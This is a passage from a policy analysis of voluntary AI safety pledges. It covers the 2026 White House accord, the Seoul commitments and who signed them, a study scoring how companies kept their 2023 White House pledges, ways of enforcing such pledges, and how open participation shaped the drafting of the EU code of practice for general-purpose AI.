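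The accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny, because it requires an independent assessment, but it is much weaker on when companies should stop. Its four layers leave out the risk thresholds and the promise to hold back a model, both of which companies accepted at Seoul, although the board committee could presumably order a company to stop.

It is uncertain how much the companies had to change. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. An independent board committee that receives auditors' reports on model safety may have been new for some companies. None of the four layers includes giving these reports to the government or the public.

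### Six signatures

Trump signed the accord along with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. Musk signed for xAI, which is part of his company SpaceX, so later White House statements list SpaceX instead.

Nvidia's signature is surprising because, although the company trains some AI models, it is mainly a chip maker, and none of the other three chip makers at the lunch signed. Huang's canvassing for the accord probably explains the signature better than any definition of a frontier developer does. It would have been awkward for him to ask others to sign something he wouldn't sign himself.

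Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Bezos were at the lunch. Neither company appears to have given a public reason. They probably do not object to voluntary pledges in general, since both signed the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the New Delhi commitments.

Microsoft and Amazon may not have signed because a week was too short for their lawyers, especially as the accord involves the board of directors. Bezos had also stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so he may not have been the right person to commit the company. That wouldn't explain Microsoft's missing signature, because Nadella runs Microsoft. The drafters may instead have wanted only the companies they saw as leading developers, and never asked Microsoft or Amazon to sign. In that case, the missing signatures would not show what the two companies thought of the text.

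Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was something "the whole industry could come to", which suggests that he wanted others to join. The accord seems to have no procedure for *accession* (joining an agreement after others have written and signed it). The White House met the same six companies in December, so the group apparently had not grown by then.

### The December deadlines

On the day of the lunch, Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry, and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". A few days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. All three were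 on the lunch list. The job of watching the companies therefore went to officials rather than executives, which had not been clear from Trump's remark that the companies would be "policing each other".

The accord had no dates until task force members met representatives of the six companies on 3 December. The White House published the results that evening.

| Promise | Date | What remains open |
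|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | How large the team must be and what it can stop |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | When the full controls must be working |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | How high the minimum is |
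| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether it happens, since this is only an aim |

The last promise is softer than the others. The White House said that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Boards of large companies schedule meetings far in advance, so the weaker wording may just be practical. The order of events is also a little odd. An auditor hired in late December will hardly have started work by January, so a board committee that meets then may have little to review except the company's plans.

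There is still no penalty for missing any of these dates. A company that missed one would be embarrassed and might anger the president, which could be serious because this administration had restricted the release of two models that summer without waiting for Congress. The dates make embarrassment more likely, since journalists can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor.

### What other people were asking for

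The accord came during an unusually intense argument about AI safety. Several developers had called for the industry to pace the development of frontier models, and Duball wrote that no one had argued for this more loudly than Amodei. The accord does not address pace, so a company with all four layers in place could train its next model as quickly as before if its own controls allowed it.

Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He reportedly wrote the draft, and Amodei, who wanted a slowdown, signed a text without one. This isn't clear evidence that Zuckerberg got his way by writing the draft, because Trump would almost certainly have refused to sign a limit on speed even if Amodei had written the first draft and included one. Trump had promised that same morning never to "stifle the growth" of the technology,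 and said that he would not support calls for guardrails.

Some pacing was already happening without an agreement. OpenAI had halted the release of a new model the day before the lunch, and Sam Altman said on television that his company was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. Pacing is easier for a company when its rivals are also cautious, so people who want a slowdown usually want companies to agree on one. The lunch brought together most of the executives needed for such an agreement, but the text they signed did not include one.

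Senate negotiators were discussing a *duty of care*, a legal obligation for AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and a power for the government to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a change many companies would welcome. The accord imposes no duty of care and creates no blocking power, but it doesn't protect the companies from state laws either.

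Solender (2026) reported in mid-September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. By the morning of the lunch, the bipartisan safety talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

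Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, also tried to pass an AI safety bill on the Senate floor that week, but a Republican objection blocked it. He promised to keep pushing for it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (1 October 2026). Two of his other bills passed, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency, so the objection does not seem to have been to everything he proposed.

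The main talks on the Senate's plans had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so the timing gives little support to the idea that the accord ended those plans. But the lunch had already been in the news for several days when the talks stalled, and some senators may have preferred to wait for its outcome.

### A first step or a replacement for law?

Supporters see the accord as a first step that competing companies could all accept. Zuckerberg said it was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Amodei also called it a start but seemed less satisfied. He told reporters that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

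Critics see the accord as companies policing themselves in place of a law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of trusting self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents, and expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. The accord includes none of these, though it leaves room for a later law.

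The politicians' remarks mostly support the critics' reading. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Trump argued that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although six companies promised that same day to let outside auditors do so.

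The December meeting is some evidence for the supporters' view, because an administration that wanted only a photograph with the executives had little reason to come back two months later and set dates. But the companies are still policing themselves, though in more detail. A better test will come if Congress considers a bill that turns the four layers into law. The signatories said this might eventually make sense, so they would find it hard to justify opposing it.

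### What difference did the guest list make?

The accord is generally light probably more because the administration already preferred a hands-off approach than because of who was invited to the lunch. Inviting twenty professors and union leaders would have made the lunch less friendly, but Trump would still have had to agree to any resulting accord.

But the White House probably had no strong views on most of the details. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in both the August testing framework and the September accord, and both were voluntary. Officials drafted the August framework and had the government test models, while the September accord was drafted by a company and left the checking to auditors the companies would hire. Since the same four developers took part each time, the change seems to have more to do with who wrote the draft than with who was invited.

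This comparison has limits. The August framework was about what models can do, especially hacking, while the accord is mainly about whether companies keep their own controls working. The government's tests also continued, so there was less need to include them in the accord. The officials who edited the September draft could have added a role for the government if they had wanted one.

The absence of auditors and independent evaluators may have mattered more than the absence of campaigners. A professional auditor would probably have asked which standard the auditors were supposed to use. Naming one would have been an easy improvement, and Trump had little reason to oppose it. The companies did not promise even minimum internal standards until December, and those will still be their own. But an auditor who came only to the lunch on 29 September would have been too late to change much. She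 would have needed to be among the people Zuckerberg sent the draft to the week before.

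## Which firms do the pledges bind, and do they keep them?

External auditors can check only the companies that hire them, and so far only the accord's six signatories have promised the White House to do so. Many other companies can train a strong model. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments still cover more of them than any other safety pledge, with 20 companies from six countries having signed since the Seoul summit of May 2024. No court can enforce the commitments, so they bind a company only as far as it keeps its word or fears the consequences of breaking it.

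### What the Seoul signatories promised

The first 16 signatories included all seven companies that had made pledges to the White House in July 2023. The others were Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, according to METR: Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

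At the centre of the text is the promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model that no safeguard can keep below them. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, shows what else each company promised to do:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Explain how it chose its thresholds, and monitor how close its models are to them.
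3. Decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.
4. Give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to do all this, and tell the public how it is going, unless that would increase the risk or give away too much commercially.

The companies were to publish safety frameworks covering these points by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also affirmed eight existing good practices, such as testing models for severe threats and helping users recognise AI-generated images. These practices match the eight White House pledges of 2023 almost item by item. So Mistral, Naver, Zhipu and others accepted a version of promises that the White House first negotiated with seven American companies.

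The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined much as in the Bletchley Declaration. Read literally, that definition would excuse a signatory whose best model was always a few months behind the most advanced ones. IBM and Samsung could reasonably say they have never had a frontier model.

### Who has signed what

The table compares some of the main developers of strong models in December 2026. The column for the European code follows the European Commission's list of signatories.

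| Developer | Home | Model weights | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | European code | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Mainly closed | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Closed | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Mainly closed | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | US | Mainly closed | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | US | Open and closed | July | Yes | No | Yes |
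| Amazon | US | Open and closed | July | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | US | Open | September | Joined later | No | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Open and closed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | China | Mainly open | No | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | Open | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | China | Open and closed | No | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all four pledges in full. They also make the strongest public models, so coverage of the very best models is good, but it is much worse for models that anyone can download. Moonshot AI, which makes the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has signed none of the pledges in the table. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. The best American open-weight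 model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

This limits what a promise to hold back a model can achieve. Suppose a signatory finds that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and withholds it as promised. If an open-weight model reaches the same level six months later, the promise has only delayed the danger by six months. The delay is useful, especially if someone uses it to prepare, but it is much less than the promise seems to offer.

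The hosts may not be to blame for these gaps. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, so they were not obvious choices for that year's meetings. But companies were still joining the Seoul list in February 2025, when DeepSeek was already famous. It is unclear whether anyone asked DeepSeek to sign.

Chinese developers have made promises at home as well. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Chinese law also requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though Zhang and colleagues note that the rules deal mainly with content and security and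 less with catastrophic risk.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

### Scoring the 2023 pledges

The most thorough check on whether companies keep their pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges: seven that signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024.

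They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the pledges. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity, insider threat detection, and limits on staff access. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

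The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper puts the average at 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the scores it lists.) This is worrying because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. But the study measured what companies disclosed, and they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company might guard its weights well and not say how, to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore show only that outsiders had little evidence of good security at most of these companies.

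Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that produced either. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the NIST consortium, so a company could partly keep a promise to one part of the government by joining a group convened by another. Wang and colleagues did not think that membership alone showed a company was sharing anything about risks, and gave only seven companies the point for that.

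Vague wording made the scoring harder. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying how. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, but another scorer could fairly have given it zero because, as the researchers noted, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also can't show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. Every company reported what its models could do, as one would expect of companies trying to sell them. Measuring the pledges' effect requires knowing what each company was doing before it signed and what it would have done without signing. Partly to make this clearer, the researchers recommended that companies report within six months of a pledge on what they have done.

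### Did the first companies invited do better?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The first group signed only about seven weeks earlier, and both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so the extra time probably explains little of the gap.

Six of the seven first signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies developing frontier AI, and those six had the highest scores in the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Helping to settle the pledges might have made the first signatories feel more responsible for keeping them, but it doesn't seem to have had that effect on Inflection, which lacked the others' resources and connections. Inflection is only one company, though, and an unusual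 one, since Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

Size doesn't explain the scores very well either. Anthropic is much smaller than Apple and Nvidia but outscored them by 67 and 30 points. Whether a company builds frontier models seems to matter more. Companies that do already employ people to test models for dangerous capabilities and write reports about them, while a company like Salesforce may have nobody who does similar work.

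The wording of the commitments could have produced the same pattern, because some of them hardly apply to companies that mainly use other people's models, most obviously the commitment to protect model weights. In the published scores, the July signatories earned 8 of a possible 21 points for it and the September signatories earned none. Yet excluding it would raise the two groups' averages to about 72 and 50 per cent and narrow the gap only from 24 points to 23. The least applicable commitment therefore explains very little of the difference, though others may have favoured frontier developers in less obvious ways.

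The White House changed the wording between the two rounds. In July, the pledges covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September, they covered any model more powerful than the best one the company itself had made. This was probably because several of the new signatories might never have built anything better than GPT-4, in which case the July wording would have committed them to nothing. This is a small but fairly clear case in which inviting more companies changed the text and, unusually, made a pledge apply to more models.

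Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. I doubt any other factor explains as much.

### Eight missing frameworks

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it requires companies to publish a safety framework. By late 2025, months after the Paris deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had not. METR also did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues gave the same total in a paper for a June 2026 conference, and still counted none of the three Chinese signatories.

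Some of these companies had sounded keen when the commitments came out. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman, for example, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, according to the UK government.

Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, but only three of the nine from elsewhere had: Cohere, G42 and Naver. Size again explains little, since Magic, a small company, published one and Samsung's did not count. American companies may have faced more pressure from rivals, researchers and journalists who cared about frameworks. The wide guest list at Seoul brought in more signatures than frameworks. A host that wants a norm to spread abroad probably has to keep pressing companies after the summit ends. The UK Government's page for the commitments lists the signatories but doesn't track whether they followed through.

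A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found that most companies had no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions. They also kept a lot of discretion at the points that mattered most. Companies could improve substantially just by copying the best parts of each other's frameworks.

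### Promises that shrank

The same assessment found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The best-known change is Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone when competitors might not follow. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

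This looks like a breach of the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks no safeguard can contain, but the Seoul text also states that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" if they explain the changes publicly. That provision covers every numbered paragraph, including the one with the promise to stop. Anthropic did give its reasons, so it can argue that it complied with the wording of the commitments while removing the part that many people valued most.

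Anthropic had earlier followed its framework even when this required extra work. In May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of the framework's thresholds, so it released the model with stronger security and better protection against misuse. A company seems more likely to keep a promise that requires such safeguards than one that could stop it from competing.

Frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its word, because they must first work out which version of its framework applied at the time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. Some revisions may be improvements, and a framework that never changed would soon be out of date.

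### What can hold a company to its word?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and considered voluntary pledges by frontier developers the weakest in design. Under one of his tests, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, a company is accountable only if outsiders can see what it does and a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The Seoul commitments give outsiders some view of what companies do, but very little power to demand explanations or impose consequences.

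**Reputation** takes no resources to use, but it works only if people notice a broken promise and care about it. Wang's scores and METR's list make broken promises easier to notice. But eight Seoul signatories missed a public deadline, and probably few of their customers heard about it. Reputation should work better on a company that sells itself as careful, such as Anthropic, than on one that hardly mentions safety. This is a little unfair, since the companies that promise most get the most criticism.

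Consumer protection law can make a company liable for breaking a public promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2019, Meta agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle the commission's accusation that it had misled users about their privacy. EU law goes further and can treat a company as misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. In both places, whoever brings the case would have to show that the broken promise was likely to affect consumers' decisions, which is easier for a promise about children's data than for one about biological weapons.

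An American case would also need a willing regulator. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made the commission's chairman in January 2025, attended the December meeting on the accord as a vice chair of the White House task force, Stan reported. He could be well placed to notice a broken promise, or reluctant to embarrass companies that the president has praised, but there is no sign yet of which.

Procurement gives a government more direct power, because the government can write a safety promise into a contract and refuse to pay a company that breaks it. This would be a natural next step for the accord, since some of its signatories sell to the government. It would have less effect on a developer that sells little to governments, and almost none on a foreign developer whose model anyone can download for free.

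Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value. American courts tend to dismiss claims over vague, optimistic statements, so a shareholder would struggle to win a suit over the phrase "robust internal controls" but might do better with a false statement that the company had hired an auditor. But investors may not want to enforce a safety pledge if keeping it would delay a profitable product.

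Vague wording weakens all of these methods, and companies often help choose the wording. The European code rewards companies for signing something more definite. Its signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines under the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

The California and New York laws on safety frameworks work more directly by requiring large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, whether or not they signed a pledge, according to Zhang and colleagues. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The maximum penalties are $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Even $3 million is 0.3 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so the embarrassment of an official finding may matter more than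 the fine.

These laws could also weaken frameworks, because a company that must follow whatever it writes has a reason to promise less. About a month after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence. A regulator could reduce the temptation by setting a minimum that every framework must meet.

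## Did open participation change the European code of practice?

The laws in California and New York let each developer decide what its own framework promises. The European Union wrote the duties into law first, then asked a large group of people to help draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI that spells out how companies could meet those duties. Any organisation with a relevant interest could apply to take part, which makes the code a useful contrast to the White House lunch and the smaller sessions at Bletchley and Seoul. The comparison is imperfect because those meetings were not backed by law.

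### What the law requires and what signing adds

The EU's AI Act puts duties on *providers*, the companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. A provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The first two duties don't apply to most free open-source models. If a model may pose a "systemic risk", its provider must also test it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists both groups of duties in its chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

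According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. GPT-4 had already passed that level in 2023, so the threshold is no longer very high.

The code adds no duties of its own. Because it is a recognised way to comply with the Act, the Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following it. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission expects it to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code, so the code serves as a standard even for companies that reject it. Providers that don't sign may also get more requests for information and for access to their models.

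Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. In principle, this weakened the position of any company that held out for a softer text, since it might get a stricter one instead. But the threat probably worried companies less than it might seem, because by early 2025 the Commission was promising to ease the burden on technology companies.

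### Who wrote the drafts

The European Commission (2024) published an open call on 30 July 2024 and gave applicants until 25 August, less than four weeks during the European summer holidays. It invited model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry groups, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. The AI Office checked applicants' eligibility. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants over the whole process.

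The AI Office gave the drafting to 13 independent experts rather than to the participants. It appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways of reducing those risks, and governance inside companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had told the Seoul summit that pledges needed regulation to accompany them, chaired the technical group. According to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. By contrast, Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the White House accord.

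The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing. They sent 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's final total was over 1,600. If it counted all submissions in the same way, roughly 500 more came in after the third draft, which would fit with that draft being the most controversial.

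### How the text changed

The table follows three provisions through the drafts.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Rights risks listed, but not discrimination by name |
| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Proposed | Separate commitment | Kept | Kept, except for models similar to ones already judged safe |
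| Copyright checks on datasets from others | "Due diligence" | "Due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | Copyright measures mostly limited to web crawling |

#### The list of risks

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Commenting on the draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the chairs to widen the last risk by removing the words "large-scale", since a provider might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities, and "illegal", since it was unclear how existing law would apply to these models. The chairs seem to have made neither change, as both words were still in use when companies attacked the provision some weeks later.

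The second draft split the list of risks into systemic risks, which providers had to assess, and optional "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then argued in confidential papers that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional group. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that saw the papers, found that the companies had used identical wording. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* recounts that the third draft moved discrimination to the optional group.

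A clause softened after a particular company objected to it is better evidence of influence than anything available for the Seoul commitments. But the chairs could also have had a legal reason for the change. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a fairly old model can discriminate when it sorts job applications, so discrimination could fall outside the definition. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow and pointed out that the Act's own examples of risk include harmful bias and discrimination. Reasonable lawyers could presumably disagree. A record of why the chairs changed their minds would help show whether the company's objection influenced them.

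Civil society participants objected to the move in joint letters, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament told the Commission of their "great concern". Companies had long argued that whoever builds a product on a model is better placed to deal with such harms. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) replied that the Act was clearly intended to make model providers assess all systemic risks, whatever duties others had. It added that the task was practical because an engineering consortium had already produced a list of hazards for general-purpose models.

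The critics won some of this back. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), an analysis for the think tank European Policy Centre, reports that the final code no longer ranks the risks in two tiers. The code includes threats to fundamental rights and requires signatories to consider whether other dangers, such as major accidents or harm to mental health, are systemic. It did not restore discrimination by name, and Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add it at the next revision.

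This is probably the clearest effect of open participation. People who would never have been invited to a White House lunch read a draft, objected to a specific change and saw part of it reversed four months later. The members of parliament may have had more influence than the letters, but they had a published draft to criticize, which the public did not have before the 2026 accord.

#### Outside evaluation

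The first draft proposed external testing of models with systemic risk, as The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported, and the second made it a separate commitment. Someone at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies pushed back. The final code still requires outside assessment of new models with systemic risk and gives evaluators free access to the most capable versions. A model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies is exempt. Torchio and Goodger thought companies might not use this exemption much, because they like to present each new model as different from the last.

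This is much firmer than what several of the same companies accepted at Seoul. The 2026 accord, which came out of a closed meeting, also requires outside scrutiny, but its auditors check the company's controls, while the code's evaluators examine the model.

Late in the process, the chairs also removed protections for whistleblowers and a requirement for providers to assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. It is unclear who asked for either cut. Full reports on a model are due only when the company releases it, so the AI Office may learn about a dangerous capability months after the company's own staff began using the model. Torchio and Goodger wanted providers to share interim reports earlier.

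#### Smaller firms and copyright

The second draft promised small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply "where appropriate". Article 56 already required the code's performance indicators and reporting duties to take account of a company's size, so small firms did not have to win this concession. The third draft dropped performance indicators altogether. This saved all signatories some work, but it also removed some of the most specific parts of the text, which outsiders could have used to check on a signatory.

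Copyright caused the biggest fight. Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof", making companies show that they had respected copyright. The drafters conceded several points in the third draft, most visibly by replacing firm duties with reasonable efforts. Torchio and Goodger read the final code as still putting the burden on providers, but mostly for material they collect by crawling the web. Other ways of gathering data, such as taking it from a platform's own users, largely fall outside these measures. Writers and publishers were in the working groups throughout, but their participation did not prevent the copyright rules from being weakened.

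### The provider workshops

Model providers could join the working groups like everyone else, and the Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl focused on this arrangement in their April 2025 report. They counted 15 American companies on the workshop list, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

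The other 350 or so organisations had far less chance to talk to the chairs. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on each other's. The AI Office usually took the top ten, though some participants said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. During meetings, their representatives could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves. One representative of European writers never received the full list of participants she asked for, so she wrote down the names on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

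The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His reply is hard to reconcile with the July 2024 call, in which the Commission promised providers dedicated workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission also promised to share the minutes with all participants, but sources told the campaigners that it had not done so.

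The Commission gave a better argument when it held the first workshop in October 2024, which was that providers are the companies the code is for. The Act also gives providers priority. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up the code, while civil society "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since officials had included civil society without having to. Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, when it told the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

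The chairs do not appear to have answered the report directly. They had written in the second draft that they tried to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, and they planned the extra workshop for civil society when the third draft came out.

Corporate Europe Observatory's description of the workshops is specific, and official documents confirm that they took place, though the group campaigns against corporate lobbying and could be expected to criticize them. Its account of what the workshops achieved is less convincing. Google and Microsoft sent their papers on discrimination to national governments, which any company could have done without a workshop. Without the minutes, outsiders cannot tell what the companies won in the workshops themselves.

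The campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised submissions, but summarising hundreds of submissions for busy chairs can give someone considerable influence.

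The process seems to have become less open as it went on. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that transparency declined around the time of the third draft. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. The American government had also written to the Commission in April to object to the code. Participation was therefore broadest when the text was at its vaguest, and a much smaller group produced the final wording. Torchio and Goodger still judged that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully.

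### Who signed, and who didn't

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the Commission's list. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, as well as much smaller European developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA. A list from April 2026 had 28 names. By September, eight of those companies were no longer listed and one had been added. The eight were all little-known, and some may never have provided general-purpose models.

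Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and warned that it would not sign the code without significant changes. It got some of those changes but still refused to sign. Access to the workshops therefore did not guarantee a signature, and Meta's refusal suggests that the chairs did not simply write what the companies wanted. A year later, Meta signed the White House accord, which has no fines.

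Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Letting companies sign by chapter reduces the risk that one reluctant company will weaken the whole text, because a company that objects to the copyright chapter can still sign the safety chapter. It also lets companies choose the chapters that suit them, though the Act's rules on the subjects of the other chapters still apply.

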